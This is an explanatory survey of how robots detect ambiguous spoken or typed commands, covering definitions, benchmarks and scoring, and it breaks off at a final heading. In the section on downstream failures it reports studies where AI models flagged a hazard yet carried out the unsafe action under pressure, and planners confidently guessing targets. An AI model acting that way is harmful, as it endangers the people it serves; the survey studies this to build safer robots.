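# Detecting ambiguous instructions before a robot acts

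## Why an ambiguous command is dangerous for a robot

People increasingly direct robots in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. A command is ambiguous for a robot when it has multiple readings that would lead to materially different actions. Ambiguity detection means noticing this before the robot acts, so that it can ask instead of guessing. The problem concerns any embodied agent, an AI system that acts on the physical world (or a simulation of it) through a body such as a robot arm. Researchers study it for homes, factories and operating rooms.

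*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to explain why the research matters. A surgeon tells a robot, "Pass me the vial from the tray." The tray holds two vials, one with a harmless herbal extract and one with a lethal anesthetic. A robot that doesn't notice that the command fits both may just pick one.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Choosing the metal bowl could wreck the microwave or start a fire. A sensible robot might therefore choose the plastic one, but if the soup is in the metal bowl, that choice is wrong too, and the robot's only good option is to ask.

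The other example comes from *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that take verbal instructions. The command is "Remove the chemicals from the table." The person probably wants the containers carried carefully to storage, but a robot might tip them over or throw them out. It is clear which objects the person means, but not what "remove" means. The survey's remedy is for the robot to ask whether the person wants the chemicals stored or disposed of.

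### From words to movement

The robot turns the bowl command into motion in several stages. A speech recognizer first turns the sound into text (a typed command skips this stage). Grounding then links the words to particular objects, places and actions in the scene. "The bowl" must be linked to one object, its referent. A planner breaks the job into steps: open the door, pick up the bowl, put it inside, close the door. Each step becomes a skill call, a short line of code that starts a ready-made routine such as "pick" or "place" and names the object to use. Finally, a controller turns the call into joint motion. Real systems merge or reorder some of these stages, but most have to do all of this work.

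A command can be misread at any of these stages, starting with the microphone. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four speech recognizers on eight public datasets that included accented, noisy and impaired speech. The recognizers score about the same on standard benchmarks, but their performance varied widely in these tests, and they sometimes produced words that nobody had spoken. Results can look much better on a narrow task. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people each read 30 commands to a robot arm, and the system recognized about 98% correctly, with errors only in the longer, multi-step commands, though three speakers is a very small sample. That system also waits for the speaker to say "execute" before it passes anything to the planner, which protects against half-finished sentences but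 doesn't help it tell which of two bowls the speaker means.

Perfect transcription still leaves the grounding and the plan, and here the type of model matters.

A language-model planner is a large language model, trained mostly on text, that receives the command with a description of the scene and writes out the steps. These planners handle loose, everyday phrasing well. Their main weakness, according to Ren and colleagues, is that they produce plausible but wrong plans with full confidence. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives an industrial example in which the command is "Put a bolt in tray 1" and the work cell stocks three types of bolt. A planner can write an orderly plan for any of the three.

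A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text, so it can examine the counter, which sometimes helps. But Ding and colleagues argue that the models people use to locate objects in 3D scenes have a built-in bias because their designers made them to "find the best answer" to a request, assuming that it has one. Some bowl will always be the best match, even if it is only slightly better than the others.

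A vision-language-action model (VLA) maps images and an instruction directly to robot movements. It often produces no written plan or skill call naming an object, so a person or a checking program has little to inspect before the arm moves. It is also unclear how much these models rely on the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested several VLAs in simulation with empty or wrong instructions. On a test suite where the scene alone reveals the task, one of them, π0.5, still completed 31.6% of tasks with no instruction, compared with 91.0% with the proper instruction. On a suite where the same scene allows several tasks, its success without an instruction fell to 5.8%.

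*LangForce* (2026) reports a similar pattern, comparing a model trained with language to one trained on images alone. The image-only model came close to the full model on three test suites, with success rates between 86% and almost 100%. On the fourth, where the same scene is used for several tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the full model. The paper's explanation is that without language to specify the task, a model falls back on whatever was most common in its training data. A VLA plausibly does much the same with an ambiguous command, choosing a bowl based on what was common in training when the words don't identify one.

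A VLA can repeat a habit from training even when the instruction is clear. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six VLAs by swapping the positions of the requested object and another one while leaving the instruction unchanged. Five of them closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had stood during training, and so at the wrong object. The sixth, π0.5, reached the right object in 42 of 200 attempts.

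### Why nothing downstream fixes it

Suppose the planner chooses the metal bowl. The grasping routine finds that the arm can reach the bowl and hold it without hitting anything, and the controller carries it to the microwave and sets it down neatly. Every stage after the planner's mistake has worked correctly, and the task is a success by every measure those stages have.

Feedback from the robot's sensors does little to reduce this danger. Yao and colleagues criticize SayCan, a well-known early language-model planner, for assuming that every skill works faultlessly and for running without feedback from the robot's body. Later planners do revise their steps when something goes wrong, but the sensors can detect only whether the bowl arrived, not whether it was the one the person had in mind.

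A capable model may flag a hazard and still take the unsafe action. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) pairs harmless-sounding instructions with a hazard in the scene, such as a request to refrigerate some items when one of them is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents. When six models described in a chat what a robot should do, they chose the unsafe action in 14% of episodes. When the same models controlled a simulated arm, they did so in 47%. The increase came from the three models with downloadable weights, while the three closed models showed no measurable increase. In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted.

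These were hazards rather than ambiguities, and a scripted operator pressed the model to go ahead whenever it declined, so the percentages do not carry over to ambiguous commands. The 73% is still worrying for anyone building an ambiguity detector, because it means that a system can describe the problem and then act anyway. A detector is therefore useful only if it can stop the robot from acting.

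### What a body changes

A robot that misreads a command may do something it cannot undo, such as spilling acid or injecting an anesthetic. When a chatbot misreads a question, the person sees a strange answer and rephrases, losing only a few seconds. Yao and colleagues write that small errors in the physical world can make a task fail, while minor ambiguities in pure language or vision tasks rarely have catastrophic results.

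The danger is greater because the person cannot review the action before the robot starts it. An arm reaching for the left-hand vial looks much like one reaching for the right-hand vial until it has almost arrived, and the surgeon may be looking at the patient. An emergency stop helps only if someone is watching and knows that something is wrong.

A wrong guess is often hard to notice, because a robot that has guessed moves as smoothly as one that had no need to guess. *CLARA* (2026), which presents a system for asking people about vague commands, reports that vision-language models without specific guidance tend to overestimate their ability to ground such commands, and that the outcome is in many cases drastically different from what the person wanted. Ding and colleagues give an example that involves no movement. Someone asks a home system whether the kitchen stove was off when they left.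 The system checks the main stovetop and answers yes, so the person stops worrying while a portable induction cooker is still running in the corner.

When a robot guesses wrong about what a command means, the result is often no worse than a second trip to the counter. In a minority of cases, though, the possible meanings differ enough to make a wrong guess dangerous, and a robot that does not detect the ambiguity cannot identify those cases.

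### Has it happened?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of a robot injuring someone because it misinterpreted an ambiguous command. Robots have hurt people, but the reports give other causes. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists several involving humanoid robots. In *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), the robot failed to detect a child and continued its routine. *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a malfunctioning robot that collided with an elderly spectator. *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes a robot's attack on someone offering a handshake to a programming or sensor error. According to Fortune (2023), a robot at Tesla's Texas factory pinned an engineer who had not realized it was still switched on.

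The closest real case involves a car, the Lynk & Co Z20 electric SUV. On February 25, 2026, someone in a Z20 on a dark highway used a voice command to turn off the reading light, and the headlights went out too. Attempts to switch them back on failed, and the car hit a guardrail (Global Times, *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue*, 2026). Nobody appears to have been hurt. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), the command was "turn off all reading lights", and the software interpreted it as referring to all the vehicle's lights.

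That command was clear, but the software misread it, which is a different failure from guessing between two reasonable interpretations. In the following days, owners of other electric cars tested their own and found the ambiguous version. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, writes that the cars mostly blocked explicit requests to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted vaguer requests about any or all lights. "Turn off all lights" is dangerously ambiguous when a driver says it at night wanting only a dark cabin, because the car may turn off the headlights too.

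Some cars have a check between the voice system and the headlights, which Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) calls a "safety gate". It checks the speed and the time of day, and refuses a dangerous command or requires a second confirmation. After the crash, Lynk & Co changed its cars so that drivers can turn off the headlights only by hand while the car is moving. Both measures work even when the software misunderstands the command. But they require an engineer to foresee the particular danger, which is feasible for headlights and much harder for a robot that may meet any object in a kitchen.

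The evidence that ambiguous commands to robots are dangerous comes from constructed scenarios, simulations, and accidents in which one person misunderstood another, for instance in operating rooms. This evidence is weaker than the tone of some papers suggests. But the lack of reported robot accidents caused by misread commands is not very reassuring, because few robots so far take free-form commands around the public, and an accident report that lists only "malfunction" as the cause would not show whether the robot had misread a command.

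### Scoring a detector

A detector can miss an ambiguity by passing an ambiguous command as clear, or raise a false alarm by flagging a clear command as ambiguous. The verdicts on the ten commands below are invented and include both kinds of mistake.

| Command | Scene | Truth | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pass me the vial" | Two different vials | Ambiguous | Flags | Correct |
| "Place the bowl in the microwave" | Plastic bowl, metal bowl | Ambiguous | Flags | Correct |
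| "Put a bolt in tray 1" | Three types of bolt | Ambiguous | Flags | Correct |
| "Remove the chemicals from the table" | Storage cabinet, waste container | Ambiguous | Passes | Missed ambiguity |
| "Bring me the chair by the window" | Four chairs, one by the window | Clear | Flags | False alarm |
| "Hand me the red mug" | One red mug, two blue | Clear | Flags | False alarm |
| "Pick up the backpack" | One backpack | Clear | Passes | Correct |
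| "Close the top drawer" | One cabinet, three drawers | Clear | Passes | Correct |
| "Give me the scissors" | One pair of scissors | Clear | Passes | Correct |
| "Stop" | Arm in motion | Clear | Passes | Correct |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged commands that are ambiguous, here 3 of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of ambiguous commands that the detector flagged, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Low recall means the detector misses many ambiguous commands, and low precision means many of the robot's questions are unnecessary.

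The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the ambiguous commands, this is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67. For the clear commands, with a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 4/6, it is about 0.73. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.70.

Macro-F1 is useful because accuracy can overstate how well a detector finds ambiguous commands. If six of ten commands are clear, a detector that calls all ten clear has 60% accuracy. Its F1 is 0 on the ambiguous commands and 0.75 on the clear ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.38. Real models behave like this. Ding and colleagues collected 22,081 commands, a little under half of them clear. On these, the video model LLaVA-NeXT-Video judged 98% of the clear commands correctly but caught no more than 6% of any type of ambiguous command. Its accuracy was 48% and its macro-F1 was 0.35.

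Even macro-F1 does not measure the consequences of an error. It would penalize missing an ambiguity between the surgeon's two vials no more than missing one between two coffee cups, although, as Derner stresses, an unsafe action is far worse than an unneeded question.

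## What counts as an ambiguous instruction

Anyone who scores a detector needs to know which commands are ambiguous, but researchers disagree about this. Linguists look for ambiguity in the words. Computer vision researchers tend to count the objects that match the words, while some roboticists care mainly about whether a wrong guess would do harm. These approaches often give the same answer, but they give different answers for commands as ordinary as "pass me the cup".

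### Ambiguity in the words

A command is lexically ambiguous when one of its words has unrelated meanings. "Bring me the glasses" could send a robot to the bedside table or to the kitchen cupboard.

An instruction has scope ambiguity when it is unclear how much of the sentence a word like "every", "all" or "not" applies to. "Cover every plate with a cloth" could mean one large cloth over all the plates or a separate cloth for each. "Don't move all the boxes" is worse, since one person will mean that the robot must not move any of the boxes, and another that it should leave at least some where they are.

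Syntactic ambiguity arises when the same words can group in more than one way. The standard example is the command "Put the apple on the towel in the box." If "on the towel" belongs with "the apple", the listener should move the apple that is on the towel into the box. If it belongs with "put", the listener should move the apple onto the towel that is in the box.

Ding and colleagues treat all of this as separate from their own subject, which is ambiguity that depends on the instruction and the 3D scene together. The separation is useful but not clean, because the scene also determines whether ambiguous wording causes a robot trouble. Suppose a robot is told to "put the apple on the towel in the box." If the apple is on a towel next to an empty box, the command can only mean that the apple should go into the box. If the towel is already in the box and the apple is on the bare table, the command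 can only mean that the apple should go onto the towel. A program that checked only the grammar would find the same two readings in both scenes.

### How people use the scene

People do this kind of elimination while the speaker is still talking. Michael Tanenhaus and colleagues showed this in 1995 by tracking listeners' eyes. Ferreira (2013) calls the result one of the most influential in two decades of psycholinguistics.

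*Eye movements and spoken language comprehension* (Spivey, Tanenhaus and colleagues, 2002) later gave the full account. Six people wearing eye trackers moved real objects around a workspace while an experimenter read out instructions. The simplest layout had an apple on a towel, an empty towel, a box and a pencil. When listeners had heard only "Put the apple on the towel...", the empty towel seemed to be the destination, and they often glanced at it. They never did so when the instruction was "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box", which can be read in only one way.

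The researchers then replaced the pencil with a second apple, which sat on a napkin. Listeners now rarely looked at the empty towel, and did so no more often with the ambiguous wording than with the clear one. The second apple made the sentence easier to follow because "the apple" could now mean either one, so listeners used "on the towel" to identify which apple to move.

Listeners might have been too busy looking from one apple to the other to glance at the towel, so the team also tried a layout with a group of three apples in place of the pencil. Listeners could tell that "the apple" meant the one on its own, and they did not look at the group significantly more often than they had looked at the pencil. They still rarely looked at the empty towel.

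The experiment had only six listeners, and each proportion rests on 16 to 18 trials. But the team got the same results with recorded speech, which ruled out hints in the experimenter's voice, and *An Extra Cue Is Beneficial for Native Speakers but Can Be Disruptive* reports the same difference between one-object and two-object scenes in native speakers. The effect may not extend to every kind of phrase. According to *Does a walk-through video help the parser down the garden-path?*, a similar experiment with commands like "Tickle the pig with the fan" contradicted it, perhaps because "with the fan" can name an instrument, whereas "on the towel" names a place.

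Listeners also consider what is physically possible. In *Circumscribing Referential Domains during Real-Time Language Comprehension*, Chambers, Tanenhaus and colleagues (2002) asked 16 people to put an object, such as a cube, "inside the can" when there were two cans of different sizes. Listeners' eyes settled on the correct can about a tenth of a second sooner when the cube fitted only the larger can than when it fitted both. With "a can", they were faster when the cube fitted both. This is consistent with "the" leading people to look for a single suitable object and "a" leading them to expect several.

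A robot that only counts cans will therefore treat an instruction as ambiguous when a person would not. It can rule out a can that is too small for the cube, since nobody could put the cube in it. But it should not rule out a cup just because the cup is beyond its reach. The person may want that cup, and a robot that has excluded it will confidently fetch the wrong one.

Speakers rely on listeners to use the task to work out what they mean. *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts* describes a study by Brown-Schmidt and Tanenhaus in which pairs of people who could not see each other placed blocks on matching boards. When a similar block was nearby, more than half of the descriptions did not distinguish the two, as in "Put it above the red block". The partners had no trouble because the task left only one possibility; for instance, only one of the red blocks might have had enough space above it.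 A detector that ignored the task would have wrongly flagged all of those descriptions as ambiguous.

Intonation sometimes also helps resolve ambiguity. Snedeker and Trueswell, in *Using prosody to avoid ambiguity*, found that speakers used intonation to separate the meanings of an ambiguous phrase only when the scene supported both. A robot that works from a plain transcript loses this cue in the scenes where it would be useful.

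### Counting the objects that match

Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, give a formal definition based on the scene. Let u be the instruction, I the image from the robot's camera, and B(I) the set of regions in the image that might contain the target object. For each region b, the function φ(u, I, b) equals 1 if the region fits the instruction and 0 if it does not. The regions that fit form the set

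R(u, I) = { b ∈ B(I) : φ(u, I, b) = 1 }.

The instruction is ambiguous if R has more than one member and unambiguous if it has exactly one. For "pass me the white mug" and an image with two white mugs and a blue one, R contains both white mugs, so the instruction is ambiguous. Removing one of the white mugs would make it unambiguous.

Cecchinato and colleagues use this definition to build a set of Japanese commands that are ambiguous for different reasons. For some, the image contains several objects of the same kind ("pass me the mug") or with the same attribute ("pass me the white object"). Others contain a pronoun ("put it on the table"). Japanese speakers can also leave out the object, which linguists call zero anaphora, and just say "pass".

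The test applies to the instruction alone, without the earlier conversation. "Put it on the table" therefore counts as ambiguous even if the person has just said "Pick up the red mug". That makes sense for researchers who want to measure how much the conversation helps. But a robot in a kitchen has received the earlier sentence and should use it to narrow the candidate set before deciding whether to ask.

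The definition also doesn't cover an empty R, so if someone asks for a mug and the image contains none, the command is neither ambiguous nor unambiguous. R may be empty only because the mug is behind the robot. Likewise, the room may contain other mugs even when R has only one member.

### Counting the consequences

Ding and colleagues call an instruction ambiguous if it is so vague or incomplete that the robot must ask for clarification to finish the job safely, or else make a hazardous guess. They distinguish four types of ambiguity.

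Instance ambiguity occurs when a general noun fits several objects, as "the cup" does when there are three cups. Attribute ambiguity comes from a subjective or relative adjective, such as "comfortable" in "Please move the comfortable couch closer to the wall" when the room has several couches. Spatial ambiguity comes from words such as "left of", whose meaning depends on where the observer stands. Action ambiguity occurs when the object is clear but the verb is not. "Adjust the pillow on the bed" could mean fluffing it, straightening it or moving it aside.

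A single command can combine several types of ambiguity. "Please handle the larger chair to the left of the table" leaves open what to do, what counts as larger and whose left the person means.

Counting objects and considering consequences can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose someone says "pass me the cup" when three identical clean cups are on the table. R has three members, so the command is ambiguous by the object count, but any cup will do and no guess is hazardous. If someone says "handle the bicycle" in a room with one bicycle, R has one member and the command is unambiguous by the object count, but it doesn't specify whether the robot should move, clean or repair the bicycle.

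Ding and colleagues do not follow their own definition in an example about cups. They describe instance ambiguity as the use of any general noun that fits several objects. In the prompt they used to generate such commands, they give "Please pass me the cup" as a model answer for a scene with three cups, and they don't mention whether the cups differ in any way that matters.

Counting the objects that match an instruction can also be misleading when the instruction uses "a". "Hand me a bolt" has 200 matches if the bin holds 200 identical bolts, but the instruction is clear because any of them will do. The word "a" does not guarantee this, however. In Derner's work cell with three types of bolt, the next assembly step presumably needs a particular type.

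Counting complete readings instead of objects classifies all these cases correctly. A reading is an action that fits the command in the scene, including its object and destination. Readings that the person would accept interchangeably belong to the same group, and the command is ambiguous if there is more than one group. The three cups form one group, as do the 200 identical bolts, but the three types of bolt form three groups, and the bicycle case has one group for each meaning of "handle".

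Derner similarly defines an ambiguous instruction as one with several admissible readings that lead to different robot actions. But reaching for the left-hand cup and reaching for the right-hand cup are different actions for a robot arm, so the definition works only if it requires the actions to differ materially.

The drawback is that nobody can work out the groups from an image alone. Three cups that look the same are not interchangeable if one held peanuts an hour ago and the person is allergic to them. Researchers also disagree about who should decide whether a difference matters. Even so, this way of counting seems the best fit for robots, because it is based on what a wrong guess would affect.

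### Four difficult commands

Ding and colleagues are inconsistent about whether commands like "clean the table" are ambiguous. Their prompt for generating ambiguous commands includes "Clean the desk", which could mean organizing things, wiping the surface, removing clutter or dusting. However, their prompt for judging commands lists "clean the table/room" as acceptable vagueness, and they count it as a mistake when their system flags "clean the floor".

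Whether an instruction to wipe the table is ambiguous depends on what is on the table. If there are only crumbs, every sensible reading ends with a wiped table. If the table is covered with papers for a half-finished tax return, wiping around them and clearing them away are very different actions, and the person may be upset if the robot chooses the wrong one.

Ding and colleagues label "Open the kitchen cabinets" as instance ambiguity because there are several cabinets and the command doesn't say which one to open. That looks like a mistake. The noun is plural, so the obvious reading is that the person wants all of them open, and the paper's own definition of an unambiguous instruction allows for a fixed set of target objects. The formula for R has the same weakness, because it does not distinguish several candidates for a single target from several objects that are all wanted.

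*Interpreting plural predication* argues that sentences about "the cabinets" are underspecified, and that listeners use relevance to work out how many cabinets are meant. Someone who has just painted the cabinets probably needs every door open, while someone looking for the flour needs only enough of them open to find it. But opening them all satisfies both people and is easy to reverse, so a robot told to open the cabinets has little reason to ask which ones.

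Whether "Bring me the large chair" is ambiguous depends on the other chairs in the room, because "large" is a comparison. *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* explains that a rational speaker is more likely to say "the big dog" when there is also a smaller dog around. If the room has one armchair and one child's chair, "the large chair" is clear, and a detector that flags every relative adjective will raise a false alarm. If the room has two armchairs of nearly the same size and a child's chair, "large" rules out only the child's chair, which leaves the robot with two candidates.

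"Move the chair to the left of the table" is ambiguous if the person and the robot face each other across a round table with one chair at each side, because the chair on the person's left is on the robot's right. Linguists call the system that gives words like "left" their direction a reference frame. A viewer-centered frame depends on where the viewer is standing, so the person and the robot each have their own. An object-centered frame uses an object's own front and back. A round table has neither, but a desk does, so "left of the desk" can have a third meaning. A fixed frame uses compass points or landmarks, so "the chair on the window side" picks out the same chair for everyone.

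A robot can easily miss this kind of ambiguity because exactly one chair matches in each frame. If the robot computes R using only its own viewpoint, it will find one member, treat the command as clear, and go to the wrong chair whenever the person meant their own left. To detect the ambiguity, it has to compute R for each plausible frame and compare the results. If every frame gives the same chair, as when the person and the robot stand side by side, the robot doesn't need to ask.

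Ding and colleagues, by contrast, count too many objects as possible targets. Their prompt for generating spatial ambiguity gives the example "Turn on the lamp to the left of the desk" and treats every lamp in the scene as a possible target, because any of them could be the right one from some viewpoint. But the person and the robot each have a specific position, so most of those viewpoints are irrelevant.

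The command about the chair is also grammatically ambiguous, like the one about the apple and the towel. "To the left of the table" may identify the chair or specify where the person wants it to go.

### Is "the cup" ambiguous at all?

Many philosophers would say that "the cup" is not ambiguous, even when there is more than one cup. On Bertrand Russell's account, "the cup is dirty" means that there is exactly one cup and that it is dirty. Taken literally, this is false in any world with two cups, yet people often say such things and understand each other. A common explanation is that "the cup" is an incomplete definite description, and the speaker relies on the context to supply the rest, such as "on this table" or "that you are holding".

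On this view the phrase is not ambiguous, because "cup" means the same thing whichever cup the speaker has in mind, whereas "glasses" can mean either spectacles or drinking vessels.

When people hear "the", they seem to expect only one object of that kind, even if they can tell which object is meant. Spivey and colleagues note this about their layout, which had one apple alone and three in a group. Listeners can work out that "the apple" is the one by itself, but the phrase still sounds odd because it seems to imply there are no other apples.

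The distinction between ambiguous and incomplete commands hardly matters when deciding whether a robot should stop and ask. A robot with two different vials in front of it cannot safely continue in either case, and robotics papers generally use "ambiguous" for both.

The distinction matters more for how the robot should look for an answer. With "glasses", it can choose from a short list of meanings. With "the cup", before it counts cups, it has to work out which part of the world the person is talking about, using what they are looking at, what they have just said and what the task requires. A house may contain thirty cups, and a robot that counts them all will ask a pointless question every time someone wants the one on the table.

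The word "the" is also evidence about what the speaker believes. If a surgeon says "the vial" and the robot sees two, the surgeon may be thinking only of the vials for the current step, in which case the robot can use the context to tell which one is meant. But the surgeon may also have failed to notice the other vial. Then the robot can't make the situation safe by inferring what the surgeon was thinking, because the surgeon doesn't know there are two vials. Asking a question helps partly because it tells the surgeon about the other one.

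### Conditions that resemble ambiguity

A robot may be unable to carry out a command for reasons other than ambiguity, and "Which one?" is then often the wrong question. Derner distinguishes clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe instructions. A robot should execute clear instructions, ask about ambiguous ones, and refuse those that are infeasible or unsafe. Vagueness, missing information, poor perception and gaps in the model's knowledge also need separate treatment.

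| Condition | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Pass me the vial", with two different vials | Ask which one |
| Vagueness | "Put the plant near the window" | Choose a sensible spot |
| Missing information | "Deliver this parcel", with no destination | Use a safe default if there is one, otherwise ask for the detail |
| Infeasible instruction | "Bring me the ladder", with no ladder in the building | Decline and explain why |
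| Unsafe instruction | "Store the bleach in the water jug" | Refuse |
| Poor perception | "Pass me the saline", with the labels on two bottles facing away | Look from another angle, then ask if that fails |
| Model ignorance | "Hand me the ramekin", when the model does not know the word | Look the word up or ask what it means |

A vague word has one meaning with unclear boundaries. Dozens of spots would satisfy someone who says "near the window". Vagueness becomes ambiguity when it is unclear which of the relevant objects the word covers. Ding and colleagues give "Move the chair near the table" as one example of spatial ambiguity, in a scene where several chairs are more or less near the table. "Near" is too imprecise to select one chair, wherever the observer stands.

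Ambiguity differs from missing information in that the robot has to choose between possible meanings. If it is asked to fetch a mug and there are two, it can ask, "The red one or the blue one?" If it does not know where to take a parcel, it has to ask an open question such as "Which room?" The distinction is not sharp, and the definition that Ding and colleagues use covers both.

Whether an instruction is infeasible or unsafe depends on more than the objects in view. In Derner's scheme, an instruction that breaks a safety rule counts as unsafe even if the robot could not carry it out. An instruction is also unsafe if the person giving it has no authority to do so, so a command that is clear from a technician can be unsafe from a visitor. When a command is infeasible, a bare refusal doesn't help the person much, but an explanation such as "There is no ladder here" lets them correct a mistake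 or send the robot somewhere else.

Poor perception and gaps in its model's knowledge are problems with the robot, and the command may be clear to a person standing next to it. If the robot can read a label by moving its camera, it should do that before asking anyone "Which bottle is the saline?" Asking too early makes the person do the robot's work, and someone who is asked repeatedly may start answering without looking.

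It is hard to tell these conditions apart using only a model's confidence. A model may split its probability between two bottles because the command fits both, because it cannot read the labels, or because it lacks information about what saline is. Ding and colleagues point out that a model can also have high confidence on an ambiguous instruction and low confidence on a clear one.

### One command in four scenes

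Return to "Put the apple on the towel in the box", and suppose the robot has the whole sentence before it moves.

Suppose an apple lies on a towel, next to an open, empty box, and a robot is told, "Put the apple on the towel in the box." Human listeners may glance at an empty towel if there is one nearby, but the command is clear because only one reading is possible by the end of the sentence.

Now someone lays another towel inside the box. The person may want the apple that is on the first towel put in the box, or may want the apple put on the towel that is in the box. The sentence is still linguistically ambiguous, but the robot has no reason to ask which meaning was intended, because setting the apple on the towel inside the box satisfies both.

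The command becomes ambiguous if we take the towel out of the box and place a ripe apple on one towel and a moldy apple on another. The person could be packing a lunch or collecting food waste. The readings now lead to different outcomes that the person would care about, so the robot should ask which apple to move. If both apples were equally ripe and the person only wanted a snack, either would do.

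Finally, suppose there is one apple on one towel, but the box is taped shut and the robot cannot open it. The person's intent is clear, but the command is infeasible. The robot should leave the apple where it is and tell the person that the box is sealed.

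## Checking an instruction versus carrying it out

In all four scenes with the apple, the robot had to work out whether it could act on the command before planning how to move. Most robotics research tests only the movement. Ding and colleagues argue that checking the command is a separate task, and that systems built to carry out instructions are often bad at it.

### Two tasks, two scores

Let S be the scene and T the instruction. A system that carries out instructions is a function

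π : (S, T) → a,

where a is an action or a series of actions. Researchers usually score it by its success rate, the share of trials that end with the goal achieved, such as the cup standing on the tray.

A system that checks instructions is a function

F : (S, T) → y, where y is "ambiguous" or "unambiguous".

Ding and colleagues define the task this way and score the verdict against human annotators' labels. The score does not depend on whether any robot could lift the cup.

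If the tray holds two different vials and the instruction is "Pass me the vial", F can correctly output "ambiguous", but π can only return a movement toward one vial or the other, so it has no correct output.

The case for a separate check rests on four premises:

1. Some instructions have no single right execution.
2. A system trained to find the best match for an instruction always returns one.
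3. Success rates reward lucky guesses.
4. A model's confidence does not measure whether the instruction is ambiguous.

If these are all true, making robots better at execution won't make them notice ambiguity, and the usual scores won't reveal the problem.

The vial example shows that some instructions have no single right execution. Lucky guesses can also raise a robot's score. With two cups on the table, a robot that picks one at random is right half the time. Suppose that a fifth of the commands in a benchmark are ambiguous between two objects, and that the robots being tested handle the rest perfectly. A robot that always guesses scores 80% plus half of 20%, or 90%. A robot that stops to ask whenever it should scores only 80% if the benchmark has nobody to answer, so it ranks lower even though it is the better robot.

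The other two premises need evidence.

### Planners that guess

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested whether planners hold back when they should. They paired 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Six vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model built for robotics, then wrote plans. The models held back 41.3% of the time when an instruction named an object that was not there, but only 2.6% of the time when an instruction fitted several objects. GPT-5.4's most common failure, with 964 cases, was choosing one plausible target without asking. It held back less often when allowed more reasoning.

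Some of those guesses may have been harmless. One sample instruction is "Move the wooden block to the edge of the table", in a scene with several distinguishable blocks, and the person may not care which one moves. But harmless guesses can hardly explain a figure as low as 2.6%.

Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, studied a milder problem. They took simulated household tasks that a planner built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B could complete. They had a language model reword each task and add an earlier conversation, then replaced the names of objects with phrases such as "it" or "the heated one". Combining three degrees of vagueness with three kinds of conversation gave nine levels of difficulty and 2,700 items.

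The Llama planner succeeded 57.7% of the time when given only the reworded instruction, with every object named. Adding the conversation reduced this to 46.9%. Success fell to about 30% when the instruction no longer named the objects, and to about 22% when the conversation named hardly any either. Across the main planners, vagueness lowered success rates by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points.

The kinds of error also changed as the instructions became vaguer. A planner using GPT-4o-mini failed to identify the right object in 7.1% of the explicit items and 46.2% of the vaguest ones. Its errors in planning the actions fell from 47.9% to 29.5%, presumably because fewer attempts got far enough to fail that way. Because of this drop, the overall error rate rose by only 20.7 points, even though failures to identify the object rose by 39.1 points.

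Most of these items are not really ambiguous, since the conversation usually identifies the object and the planner ought to work out which one is meant. In some items, though, the researchers deleted the phrase that identified the object. A question might be the best response to those items, but asking one doesn't raise the success rate.

*REI-Bench* supports interpreting a command as a separate step before planning. The Llama planner's success rose by an average of 6.5 points when the model rewrote the instruction in explicit terms before planning. Just warning the model that the instruction might be vague helped less, and sometimes made it worse at clear instructions. Nearly all the planners were small, older models, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence about current ones.

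*VagueBench* (2026) describes an agent that made a sensible plan when told to wash the cabbage in the sink and put it on the counter. When the instruction was vaguer, the agent kept the outline of the task but replaced the sink with a related object, such as the faucet. This kind of mistake is easy to miss without checking each object in the plan.

### Robots that lose track of what "it" means

VLAs have similar trouble. *RoboIRG-Bench* (Akelijiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 11 simulated manipulation tasks into 40 variants in which the robot has to recover part of the instruction from context. In one, the person says the red cubes are their favorite and then asks the robot to "put one of them into the bin".

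FrameS-Modul, the system that did best with explicit instructions, succeeded with 45.8% of them. Its success rate fell to 29.8% when the instruction referred back to something already mentioned, and to 16.9% when the robot had to deduce the target, for instance by ruling out a color. A system in which a vision-language model first wrote each subgoal in words did worse with explicit instructions (37.0%) but better with the other two kinds (36.2% and 26.1%). On three of the tasks, the team replaced that model with the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Success with references to places, such as "the cube there", rose from 15.6% to 42.2%, but was still 13 percentage points lower than the same system's success with explicit instructions.

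The team also tested a real arm, which had to put a roll of tape into one of two boxes. Both policies succeeded in 9 of 10 trials when the instruction named the box explicitly, and in none when it identified the box by ruling out the other color. Random guessing would probably have done better, so mentioning the other color may have drawn the arm to the wrong box. When the instruction identified the box by its position, 13 of 20 trials failed. The paper reports a wrong-target rate of 69%, which seems to mean 9 of those 13.

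As in *REI-Bench*, each instruction has a correct interpretation, so these results measure failures to understand context. They are relevant here because the arm kept moving after the system had lost track of the target.

### Acting on impossible instructions

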